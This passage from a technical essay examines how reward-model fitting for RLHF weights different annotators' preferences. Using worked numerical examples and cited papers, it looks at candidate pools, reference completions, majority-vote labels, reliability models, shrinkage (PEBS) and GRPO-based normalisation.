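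Similar reversals can occur with opinions from real people. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability was enough to move the third answer out of first place. However, the rewards come from an assumed model of choice, and the people surveyed weren't comparing chatbot responses.

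### Comparing everything with one reference completion

Some developers compare every response with the same reference completion, such as the current model's default answer. This keeps annotation costs low and makes rewards easy to interpret, because a response's reward depends only on how often it beats the reference. But annotators never compare the other responses directly with each other.

An annotator with a fixed ranking will reject both a and b if they rank the reference above both, and accept both if they rank it below both. Either way, they treat a and b the same, so they don't influence which gets the higher reward. Only annotators who rank the reference between a and b do.

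In the medical example, suppose the reference is e, the clumsy version of the medium answer. The 60% who like thorough answers prefer both a and b to e. The 40% who like short answers prefer b to e, but e to a. So b beats e every time, a beats e 60% of the time, and b ranks above a. The 40% have all of the effective weight between a and b, because the 60% choose both over e.

If the reference is instead c, the brief answer from the first pool, the 60% choose both a and b over it, and the 40% choose it over both. Both a and b therefore beat c 60% of the time. The fitted model scores them equally even though most annotators prefer a to b, so neither group has any weight in how the model ranks that pair.

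When choices are noisy, everyone has some influence on the order of a and b, but people who find the reference far better or far worse than both have very little. The people with the most influence are those who find the reference about as good as a and b, so using a default answer as the reference is likely to give some groups more influence than others. A developer can reduce the problem by using several references or by comparing some of the other responses directly with each other.

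### How far sampling can move the result

The examples so far use particular rankings and rewards. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the best fit depends on how pairs are sampled, unless a Bradley–Terry model describes the population's choices perfectly. If the fit gets the probability for some pair wrong, some other distribution of comparisons among the same responses would change at least one reward gap.

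The proof relies on the fitted model's predicted wins for each response matching its actual wins on average across the pool. If the predicted rate at which y beats y′ is wrong, the errors for y against other responses must cancel that error. Sampling y′ more often and everything else less often breaks this cancellation, so the old rewards no longer match y's wins and the best fit has to change.

The theorem's condition is easy to meet, as the earlier mixture of consistent and random annotators showed, although the theorem doesn't prove that the change will be large or that any response will overtake another. Munos and colleagues propose learning the probability for each pair directly, which makes the result much less sensitive to sampling.

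Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show how bad things can get. In their construction, a very common response, Z, lets a tiny minority decide between two rare ones, X and Y. Here is a version with numbers:

| | Share of annotators | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, anyone who sees a utility difference of 1 between two responses picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Z makes up 98.7% of the draws, and X and Y share the rest, so nearly every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. The majority picks X over Z 1.8% of the time and Y over Z 0.7% of the time, so its preference for X over Y hardly shows in the data. The minority picks Y over Z almost every time but is indifferent between X and Z. Overall, Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z 3.2%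 of the time, so Y gets the higher reward even though the average utility of X is more than six times that of Y.

The 3% minority has an effective weight of about 52% in determining whether X ranks above Y. If all three responses were equally common, its weight would be about 9%.

This does no harm if the tuned model can produce Z, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. The construction therefore also needs a reference policy that almost never writes Z and a drift penalty that keeps Z rare. Training then favors Y over X. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss can grow exponentially with how consistently people choose. If people choose twice as consistently as in the table and the majority values X at 0.1, a minority of one person in 5,000 can be enough to cause this, and Y's average utility is then about 1/500 of X's.

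Such a mismatch between the pool and the reference policy could occur if most candidates came from a much stronger model than the one in training. But many developers sample candidates from the model they are tuning, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the comparison distribution equals the reference policy. For the case without a drift penalty, they prove that the best response is at most about 6.4 times as good on average as the one with the highest reward, whatever the comparison distribution. This limit applies if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, given the consistency assumed in the table.

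The limit disappears when the two draws depend on each other. A developer might, for instance, compare each new response mainly with the previous favourite. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses for three groups of equal size. With the same consistency as before, it begins like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
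| Second response | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| Third response | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 |

Each step takes everything from one group and gives the other two a little more. A random annotator prefers the second response to the first 50.9% of the time, because the choices of the two groups that gain modestly outweigh those of the one group that loses more. The same happens at every later step. If almost all comparisons are between neighbouring responses, the fit must give each response a higher reward than the one before it. The last response therefore has the highest reward, but its average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

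Comparing distant responses would reveal the problem, because a random annotator prefers the first response to the third about 54% of the time. The preferences form a cycle, which a developer who compares only neighbouring responses won't see. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The chain is a worst case designed for a proof, and they don't measure how much the choice of pairs affects the leaderboard.

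### Majority-vote labels

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With a large enough panel, the same response always wins a pair that splits annotators 60–40, so the 40% have no effective weight on that pair.

A fit to such labels no longer follows ordinary Borda scores. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote (Copeland's rule). In the pool a, b, e, f, the long answer a beats all three others, b beats two and e beats one. This is the ranking of the 60%, and it would stay the same even if the 40% reversed theirs.

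Small panels weaken the minority's influence but don't eliminate it. If three random annotators judge a pair that splits 60–40, their majority favours the larger group's choice 65% of the time. With 51 annotators, this rises to about 93%. In the pool a, b, e, f, the medium answer b keeps its lead with panels of three or five, but response a overtakes it once panels have 11 members. The choice of panel size can therefore change which response wins, even though it looks like a decision about data quality.

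Majority labels do make the fit less sensitive to the pool. With large panels, a beats b in both pools of the medical example, so swapping c and d for e and f no longer matters. More generally, if the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking, the fit returns that ranking whatever else is in the pool. If they form a cycle, as in the chain above, the number of contests a response wins again depends on which other responses are present. But majority labels also remove the minority's influence, so a developer could do better by keeping the individual choices and controlling the pool directly.

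### When one model scores every prompt

All of this assumes that each response to each prompt can have its own score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a comparison on one prompt affects rewards on others.

This matters most for datasets with only two responses per prompt, such as Llama 2's. If each response's score were fitted independently, every group's effective weight would equal its share of annotators, because no third response could lie between the two. But a network may learn from one prompt that people prefer medium answers to clumsy ones, and from another that some people prefer clumsy answers to long ones. It can then combine these comparisons much as if all three kinds of answer had been in one pool.

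Sharing parameters could make the reweighting smaller or larger. If the pool favours one group on some prompts and another group on others, the effects may average out. They are less likely to average out if the same models write the candidates for every prompt and leave the same gaps each time. There is little direct evidence on which is more common in large reward models.

Sharing parameters can also cause errors that free scores rule out. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response must have a higher Borda score, because it wins the direct comparison and does at least as well against everything else. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, both with the Bradley–Terry loss and with a wide range of similar losses.

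Their example has two features, which we can call formality and detail. The numbers are:

| | Formality | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators want more of both features and rank the responses 1, 2, 3. The other 40% want less formality, don't care about detail, and rank them 3, 2, 1. Annotators split 60–40 on every pair, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The formality scores are evenly spaced, so the fit gives formality a positive weight and detail a weight of zero.

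We can now add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of Response 3 slightly less formal than the original and more detailed by a larger amount. The 60% prefer this copy to the original because the extra detail outweighs the lost formality, and the 40% prefer it because it is less formal. But adding the near-copies barely changes the fitted model, which still rewards formality, so it gives the copy a lower reward than the original even though everyone prefers the copy.

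Majority-vote labels don't solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that no method restricted to weighted sums of features can guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences if it uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair. They also design a more complicated voting rule that does guarantee this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm, which violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit and can also handle real preference data.

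More flexible models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They explain the failure by noting that disagreement limits how large the reward gaps can be, so reflecting some differences between responses leaves less room for others. Differences that are large or appear in many pairs affect the loss most, and the fit may get a small or rare difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it.

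Large reward models are far more flexible than the ones in these proofs, and they usually learn their features instead of keeping them fixed. Unanimous preferences are also rare when there are many annotators. The same competition could affect ordinary disagreements, which is the more practical concern. If most pairs differ in formality and few differ in detail, people who care mainly about detail may have little influence on the fit.

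Hollender and Kraiczy also show that better pair selection can restore the guarantee for unanimous preferences when rewards are weighted sums of features. They make the differences between paired responses equally large and spread them evenly in all directions. Even then, the fitted reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Differences between real responses won't be spread so evenly, but a developer could measure which differences are common in the data and add pairs that vary in other ways.

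## Estimating each annotator's own scale

If a developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's choices and adds up the fitted rewards, annotators with larger rewards have more influence. Large rewards can come from strong preferences or from careful choices.

### What a separate fit recovers

A separate fit returns an annotator's utilities divided by their choice noise or, equivalently, multiplied by their consistency, which is one divided by the noise. These three annotators would look identical, however many times they compared responses a and b:

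| Annotator | Utility gap | Consistency | Fitted reward gap | Chooses a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, mild preference | 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Average care, clear preference | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Hurried, very strong preference | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 95% |

If the developer adds up the rewards, a careful annotator is treated as someone who cares a great deal. Suppose two annotators, each with a consistency of 1, get 1.2 more units of utility from a than from b, and a third, with a consistency of 3, gets 1 more unit from b than from a. The fitted gaps are 1.2, 1.2 and −3, so b wins even though a has more supporters and the higher total utility.

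Annotators may be inconsistent through no fault of their own. Someone who reads the responses in a second language may choose less consistently than a native speaker with the same preferences, and would lose influence as a result.

A developer can't measure an annotator's consistency just by counting how often they pick the response known to be better, because this rate also depends on how far apart the responses are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that when the rewards of the sampled responses follow a normal distribution, the share of correct labels depends only on consistency multiplied by the spread of the reward gaps. The share is 67.5% when the square of this product is 1, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10. An annotator who scores 84.3% could be about three times as consistent as one who scores 67.5%, or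 could be equally consistent and have seen gaps about three times as wide.

Giving all annotators the same test pairs solves this only if the gap between the two responses in each pair is equally wide for all of them. That may be roughly true when one response contains an obvious factual error, but it is unlikely when the responses differ in tone.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that judgements of single responses against two thresholds are enough to separate utility from noise. Suppose a response passes a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgements and a threshold of 1 in 50%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, as the paper assumes, the response's average reward and the standard deviation of the noise must both be 1. Using this to compare annotators would also require assuming that they all understand the thresholds in the same way.

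### Models that estimate reliability

Another approach is to estimate consistency and rewards together, by assuming that all annotators share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Two versions are common. In the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, annotator k has a consistency c that multiplies every reward gap:

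P(k picks y over y′) = sigmoid(c · (r(y) − r(y′))).

CrowdBT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the preference that the shared rewards produce, and a probability 1 − q of reporting the opposite:

P(k picks y over y′) = q · sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)) + (1 − q) · sigmoid(r(y′) − r(y)).

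The models differ most when the gap between the two responses is large. In the heterogeneous model, any annotator with positive consistency almost always picks the better response if the gap is wide enough, whereas in CrowdBT an annotator with a q of 0.8 still picks the worse one about 20% of the time.

Neither model separates carelessness from mild preferences. Suppose the shared reward gap between two responses is 1, but one annotator cares half as much as the others and never makes a careless mistake. This annotator picks the better response 62% of the time. The heterogeneous model assigns them a consistency of 0.5, and CrowdBT assigns them a q of about 0.76, as if they had reported the opposite of their preference nearly a quarter of the time.

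These estimates then determine how much each annotator counts. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives a procedure for fitting the heterogeneous model with consistency limited to between −1 and 1. Each time an annotator picks a response, the procedure adds half that annotator's consistency to that response's total and subtracts the same amount from the rejected response's total. A choice by someone with a consistency of 1 therefore adds five times as much as a choice by someone with 0.2. The procedure also has to set the overall scale by convention, since comparisons can't determine it.

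People who disagree with the majority fare worse, because both models treat them as adversaries and reverse their choices. Someone who reliably prefers short answers when the shared rewards favour long ones gets a consistency near −1 in the heterogeneous model, or a q near 0 in CrowdBT, and each of their votes for a short answer then counts as evidence for a long one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that the heterogeneous model has a sign ambiguity, since reversing every reward and every consistency leaves its predictions unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore can't determine which side is adversarial, and the model needs something else to decide, such as Chen and colleagues' assumption that most annotators are good.

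That assumption is reasonable for the tasks these models were built for. Jin and colleagues tested theirs on the reading difficulty of English texts and the populations of countries, where there is a right answer and an unreliable annotator should count for less. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the condition explicit by attributing couriers' disagreements about how hard a delivery route is to differences in expertise and not to "fundamental subjective preferences". On this assumption, Xie and colleagues prove that modelling reliability gives more precise scores than treating everyone alike. In their partly simulated test on reading difficulty, the gain was modest. The rank correlation with the true levels was about 0.34 for methods that treated annotators alike and at most 0.375 for those that modelled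 reliability.

But researchers have also applied the heterogeneous model to matters of taste. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fitted it to 42,306 pairs from PRISM. They modelled consistency, which they call rationality, as a function of each person's characteristics. Estimated consistency was higher than in the baseline groups by 0.28 for people aged 55 to 64, by 0.16 for people in the United States and by 0.20 for those somewhat familiar with language models. It was only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers.

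Liu and colleagues interpret a higher coefficient as more reliable judgement. It could equally mean that the group has stronger preferences, or that its tastes are closer to the shared reward function. Both alternatives are plausible, since many PRISM conversations were about values. If the coefficients partly measure agreement with the majority, weighting people by them favours the majority twice, once because it has more people and again because its estimated rationality is higher.

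### Which pairs reveal the scale

A developer may be content to estimate an annotator's utility multiplied by their consistency, without separating the two. Even this product is hard to estimate if the annotator sees poorly chosen pairs of responses.

Suppose the developer already has a set of shared rewards and wants to estimate one number for a new annotator, a multiplier that stretches or shrinks all the reward gaps. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate a quantity, is for each comparison

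p(1 − p) · gap²,

where p is the probability that the annotator picks the better response. The formula applies when the true multiplier is 1. The same expression appears in Liu and colleagues' estimates of precision. The table shows how it changes with the gap, and how many comparisons the annotator would have to make before the multiplier's standard error fell to 20%.

| Reward gap | Picks the better response | Same, if the multiplier were 1.2 | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
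|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 0.0025 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.9% | 0.20 | about 130 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 94.7% | 0.44 | about 57 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.2% | 0.28 | about 90 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.93% | 0.09 | about 280 |

Whatever their multiplier, annotators choose almost at random at a gap of 0.1 and pick the better response nearly every time at a gap of 6. A comparison gives the most information about the multiplier at a gap of about 2.4, where the annotator usually picks the better response but makes enough exceptions to count.

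*Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on selecting comparisons for reward models, also recommends pairs of responses that differ in many ways but have no obvious winner. Sun and colleagues recommend pairs that are fairly close in reward, because when one response nearly always wins, a small error in the choice rate causes a large error in the estimated reward gap. If an annotator's true rate is 50% and the sample gives 51%, the estimated gap is off by 0.04. If the true rate is 99% and the sample gives 98%, the estimate is 3.9 instead of 4.6, an error of 0.7.

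The most informative pairs differ from one annotator to another. For an annotator with a multiplier of 0.5, a comparison reveals the most about the multiplier's relative size when the shared gap is 4.8, which makes their own gap 2.4. Differences in taste matter even more. A religious annotator who sees only secular replies to a question about grief may have gaps near 0.1 throughout, while a secular annotator with firm opinions about those replies has gaps of 1 or 2. After 130 comparisons each, the developer would know the secular annotator's scale to within about 20% but would know almost nothing about the religious annotator's.

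### When every choice goes the same way

The estimate may not exist when pairs are very lopsided. Suppose an annotator compares responses a and b ten times and picks a every time. A fitted gap of 3 gives this result a probability of 61%, a gap of 5 gives 94%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.9%. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap is best, a problem statisticians call separation.

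For more than two responses, Chen and colleagues state the condition using a network in which each choice adds an arrow from the rejected response to the chosen one. A finite best fit exists only if every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Suppose an annotator always picks religious replies over secular ones but sometimes changes their mind within each kind. No arrow leads from a religious reply back to a secular one, so moving the two kinds' estimated scores further apart always improves the fit. The data therefore can't measure how strongly the annotator prefers religious replies, even though this is their strongest preference.

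Developers get a finite answer by adding a regulariser, a penalty on extreme rewards. Chen and colleagues add a virtual opponent that wins once and loses once against every response. They can give these virtual comparisons more or less weight than real ones, and this weight decides the fitted gap:

| Real comparisons, all won by a | Weight of each virtual comparison | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
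| 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 |

Chen and colleagues found that their method outperformed the baseline over this range of weights, from 0.1 to 10. They only wanted to rank items, and a scores higher than b in every row. But a developer who plans to add up rewards also needs the size of the gap between them, which differs more than fourfold between the first and third rows even though the annotator made the same choices.

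Another problem is that people who label more pairs get more influence per response, as well as more precise estimates. In the last row, an annotator who picks response a in all 100 comparisons gets a gap of 4.8, compared with 2.8 for one who picks it in all ten. The first person's preference isn't necessarily any stronger, but the extra comparisons outweigh the penalty.

The penalty also hides real differences between annotators. Someone whose true gap is 3 will pick a in all ten comparisons 61% of the time, and someone whose true gap is 6 will do so 98% of the time. When both pick a all ten times, they get the same fitted gap, which halves the second person's influence relative to the first.

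The same difficulty affects large reward models, though it is harder to see. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that even when a model predicts rewards from features, its rewards are meaningfully comparable only between responses or features connected by similar training comparisons. Where such comparisons are missing or all favor the same side, the size of the reward gap depends on settings such as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and when training stops. Developers usually choose these settings for predictive accuracy, so their effect on an annotator's influence is accidental.

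### Shrinking estimates towards the average

A penalty that pulls every reward towards zero makes an annotator with little data look indifferent. It is better to assume that such an annotator has a typical scale, and to depart from that assumption as evidence accumulates. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this approach, called shrinkage, to annotators who score single responses from 0 to 100.

Raj starts with a shared reward model and fits a line for each annotator:

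score = slope × reward + offset + noise.

The slope is how many points the annotator's score rises for each unit of reward, and the offset is the score they give to a response with a reward of zero. The final estimate of the slope is a weighted average of the annotator's own slope and the population's. The weight on the annotator's own slope is

t / (t + V), with V = noise variance / (n × variance of the rewards shown),

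where t is how much true slopes vary between annotators and n is the number of ratings. V is the uncertainty in the annotator's own slope. It falls if they rate more responses, and also if the responses they rate are more varied.

Suppose t = 1, the noise variance is 4, n = 20 and the population's average slope is 1. If the rewards shown have a variance of 1, V is 0.2 and the annotator's own fitted slope gets 83% of the weight in the estimate. If the variance is only 0.1, V is 2 and their own slope gets 33%. For an annotator whose fitted slope is 3, the estimate is 2.67 with the wider set of candidates and 1.67 with the narrower one. The annotator gave the same number of ratings with the same care, but the narrower set moved the estimate much closer to the population average. They would need 200 ratings of the narrower set for their own slope to get 83% of the weight.

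The candidates also affect t. Raj estimates t by subtracting the average V from the variance of the fitted slopes, with a minimum of zero. If the fitted slopes have a variance of 3 and V averages 2, t is 1. If V averages 4 because everyone saw similar responses, t is zero and all annotators get the population's slope, even if their scales really differ.

The same principle would work for comparisons, with V replaced by one divided by the total information from the previous table. After 20 comparisons, an annotator would keep about 90% of their own multiplier if the gap were 2.4 and about 5% if it were 0.1. These figures are rough because they apply a large-sample approximation to only 20 comparisons.

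### What PEBS gained on PRISM

Raj trained a reward model on pooled PRISM preferences, then fitted slopes and offsets for 1,394 raters who had each scored at least six responses. The test was how well each method predicted scores that it hadn't seen. These are the typical errors, measured as root mean squared error in points on the 100-point scale:

| Method | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
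| Separate slope and offset, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate slope and offset, with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately, and shrinkage adds about one and a half percentage points. Shrinkage helps most when data are scarce. Separate fits needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared line without shrinkage, but beat it with five or more when shrinkage was added. With about three ratings, even the shrunk fits did worse than the shared line. The improvement was smaller, at 5.88%, in a harder test where the method predicted ratings from a conversation it hadn't seen.

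The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. Raj proves that this must happen if every slope is positive, because multiplying one person's rewards by a positive number and adding a constant can't change their order. Shrinkage can therefore improve only estimates of how strongly someone prefers a response, not predictions of which response they prefer. The strength of the preference matters when a developer adds up the rewards of people who disagree.

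Yet the experiment gives limited evidence that it improves those estimates. On PRISM, shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by only 0.74%. Offsets reflect how high or low each person's scores are overall, and they cancel out when a developer compares the total rewards of two responses. Most of PEBS's improvement on PRISM therefore doesn't affect whose preferences count for more. Slopes mattered more for PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 ratings of harmfulness, where shrinking either part alone made predictions worse but shrinking both reduced the error by 9.66%.

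How well PEBS works also depends on the underlying reward model. In a separate test, Raj treated five quality scores from HelpSteer2, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained on coherence, the error in predicting coherence fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models gave nearly the same score to every response. This is consistent with the formula for V, since a slope is hard to estimate when the rewards barely vary, but Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. Because the "raters" were qualities of a response, the test provides little evidence about differences between people.

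The biggest limitation for preference data is that PEBS uses ratings. When Raj tried it on MultiPref, where annotators say which of two responses they prefer and how strongly, the error fell by 0.47%. The predicted reduction was 18%, based on a formula that had predicted the gains on four rating datasets to within 0.2 percentage points. Raj attributes the failure to the method's assumption that scores are normally distributed, which doesn't suit a short scale of ordered answers. A version designed for such data might do better.

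### The cost for unusual annotators

Shrinkage reduces the average error but makes some individual estimates worse. In the earlier example with a narrow set of candidates, the average squared error of a slope is 2 if the developer uses each annotator's own estimate, 1 if the developer uses the population's slope for everyone, and 0.67 with shrinkage. However, for an annotator whose true slope is two standard deviations from the average, shrinkage has the same expected error as no shrinkage, and for anyone further out its expected error is larger.

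It also predictably shifts influence among these annotators from those who feel most strongly to those who hardly care, if the developer adds up the rescaled rewards. Someone with a true slope of 3 gets an estimate of 1.67 on average and loses 44% of their influence. Someone with a true slope of 0.2 gets 0.73 on average, which more than triples theirs.

On PRISM, PEBS predicted scores better than the shared line for 72% of raters and worse for 28%. PEBS shrinks slopes most for raters with few scores, and the rater with the least certain slope kept only about a fifth of that slope. Raj warns that many of these raters may come from under-represented populations, and recommends checking how the shrinkage affects minorities when extreme views matter for a decision.

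Shrinking each person towards the average of their own demographic group would probably achieve little on PRISM, because people differ far more within groups than between them. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency explained the differences in slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offsets remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

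More informative data would directly reduce the loss of influence. With a reward variance of 1 instead of 0.1, the annotator with a true slope of 3 loses 11% of their influence instead of 44%. A developer could get the same result by collecting ten times as many ratings, but showing more varied responses is usually cheaper.

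## Putting separate rewards on one scale

Adding up annotators' fitted rewards gives careful annotators more weight, even if the estimates are perfect. Normalisation can cancel the effect of choice noise, but each annotator's weight then depends on the candidate pool.

### Dividing by the range or the standard deviation

Range normalisation sets the reward of an annotator's worst response in the pool to 0 and that of their best to 1, and places the others proportionally in between. An annotator's exchange rate is then one divided by the difference between their original rewards for the best and worst responses.

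Suppose two groups of equal size, each treated as a single annotator, value four responses as follows:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Group B | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose also that both groups have a choice noise of 1 and that their utilities are in the same unit. Group A values a 2 units more than b, and Group B values b 2 units more than a, so the raw totals tie at 10.

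If the pool contains only a, b and c, Group A's range is 4 and Group B's is 5. After normalisation, Group A's preference for a counts for 2/4 = 0.5 and Group B's preference for b counts for 2/5 = 0.4, so a wins by 0.1. Adding d raises Group A's range to 10 and leaves Group B's at 5. Group A's preference for a then counts for only 2/10 = 0.2, and b wins by 0.2. Neither group has changed its view of a or b. Group A lost influence because the pool now includes a response it strongly dislikes, even though that response is nowhere near winning.

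Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same reversal. Without d, Group A's exchange rate is 0.61 and Group B's is 0.49, so response a leads by 0.25. With d, Group A's rate falls to 0.27. Group B's rises to 0.56, because d's reward is close to the group's average and so lowers the standard deviation. Response b now leads by 0.59.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest rewards, so a single bizarre response can reduce a group's influence however rarely it appears, whereas the standard deviation depends on every response and how common it is. If d made up 1% of the pool and the other three shared the rest equally, a would still lead by 0.13 under standard deviations, but b would win under ranges. Larger pools make the problem with ranges worse because they are more likely to contain a response that one group finds terrible.

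Fitted rewards are also least reliable at the extremes. Shrinking each annotator's scale towards the average before normalizing doesn't help, because dividing by the range or standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies all of an annotator's rewards.

### Win rates against sampled comparators

Another approach replaces each reward with the probability that the annotator would prefer the response to a comparator drawn from some set. The developer calculates this probability using the annotator's own reward model.

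Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, used this method to train models that adapt to each user. In variational preference learning, a neural network summarises a few of a user's choices as a short list of numbers, and a shared reward model takes that list as an extra input. The rewards for different users were on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. The researchers replaced the raw rewards with win rates against a fixed dataset of comparators, which put every user's rewards between 0 and 1.

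Poddar and colleagues found that, in a simulated maze, policies trained on win rates reached the user's preferred goal more often than policies trained on raw rewards. Dividing rewards by the user's average reward failed badly, probably because comparisons can't determine the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward, so the average may be close to zero or negative. The researchers wanted to serve each user separately, so they didn't test whether win rates give a fair compromise between users.

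The range of win rates varies between annotators. Someone who has little preference among the responses has win rates near 50% for all of them, whereas range normalisation would stretch their rewards to span 0 to 1. Win rates therefore keep some information about the intensity of preferences, but they also keep some of the effect of choice noise.

The choice of comparators still matters. In the example, a leads by 0.02 when the comparators are a, b and c in equal proportions. Adding d puts b ahead by 0.08. Comparisons with d barely reflect Group A's preference between a and b, because Group A almost always chooses either one over d. But Group B chooses a over d 50% of the time and b over d 88% of the time.

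Averaging these win rates over all annotators gives the Borda score from the discussion of pooled models. A developer who fits separate models and then averages win rates therefore gets the same ranking as an ideal pooled fit with the same comparison distribution. But separate models let the developer change the comparators later without collecting new choices, as long as the models predict those comparisons accurately.

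### Rescaling during training

Like the candidate pool that annotators saw, the responses a model writes during training can set exchange rates. Many developers tune models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model being trained writes a group of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

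Suppose a developer trains one model for both groups, scoring half the batches of responses with Group A's rewards and half with Group B's. Training favours a if each batch contains a, b and c, and favours b if each also contains d. The margins are the same as before, but the model now writes the pool of responses after annotation has ended, and training changes what it writes. If the model learns to avoid d, the standard deviation of Group A's rewards shrinks and training favours a again. The groups' influence can therefore shift during training without any new preference data.

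This happens only if the developer normalises each group's rewards separately. If the developer instead adds the raw rewards and applies GRPO to the total, GRPO divides both groups' rewards by the same number, so their relative influence on that prompt stays the same. The division does change how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts. With only two responses, for example, GRPO always returns +1 and −1, whether the totals differ by 0.1 or by 10.

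Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose keeping a running mean and standard deviation for each preference group instead. The groups can come from known user identities or from an algorithm that clusters similar users. Their method, P-GRPO, calculates

advantage = (reward − group's running mean) / group's running standard deviation,

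where the advantage is the number that tells training how strongly to encourage a response.

For example, suppose a group's rewards have so far had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and two new responses score 4 and 4.4. GRPO gives them −1 and +1. P-GRPO gives them 0.5 and 0.7, so it treats both as better than usual for this group and keeps the difference between them small. A group's strong preferences on one prompt can therefore count for more than its weak preferences on another. But P-GRPO still gives every group the same overall spread, even if the outcomes matter more to one group.

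Old responses also continue to affect the running statistics. Suppose every prompt is like the one in the example. During the first half of training, d makes up a quarter of the responses, and then the model stops writing it. The other three responses are equally common throughout. By the end, GRPO favours a by 0.25 again, but P-GRPO still favours b by 0.38, because Group A's standard deviation includes all the earlier appearances of d.

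Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO suppresses groups that are very easy or very hard to satisfy, but their illustration doesn't show a benefit of P-GRPO. In it, three groups approve of 90%, 10% and 50% of responses, and the average size of the advantage under ordinary GRPO is 0.6, 0.6 and 1. Under P-GRPO, the running mean and standard deviation for the first group would settle at 0.9 and 0.3, which again gives an average of 0.6, and the averages for the other two groups would also stay the same.

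The experiments are more informative. In the main one, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, had to predict which of four films a user watched next. The data came from about 6,000 users of the film-rating site MovieLens, whom the researchers clustered by age, gender and occupation. These are the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
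| Running statistics for everyone together | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Separate statistics for each cluster, current batch only | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, twenty clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters assigned at random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared when the clusters were random, which suggests that the grouping matters. Estimating each cluster's standard deviation from the current batch alone worked less well, probably because a batch contains too few responses from rare clusters for a reliable estimate.

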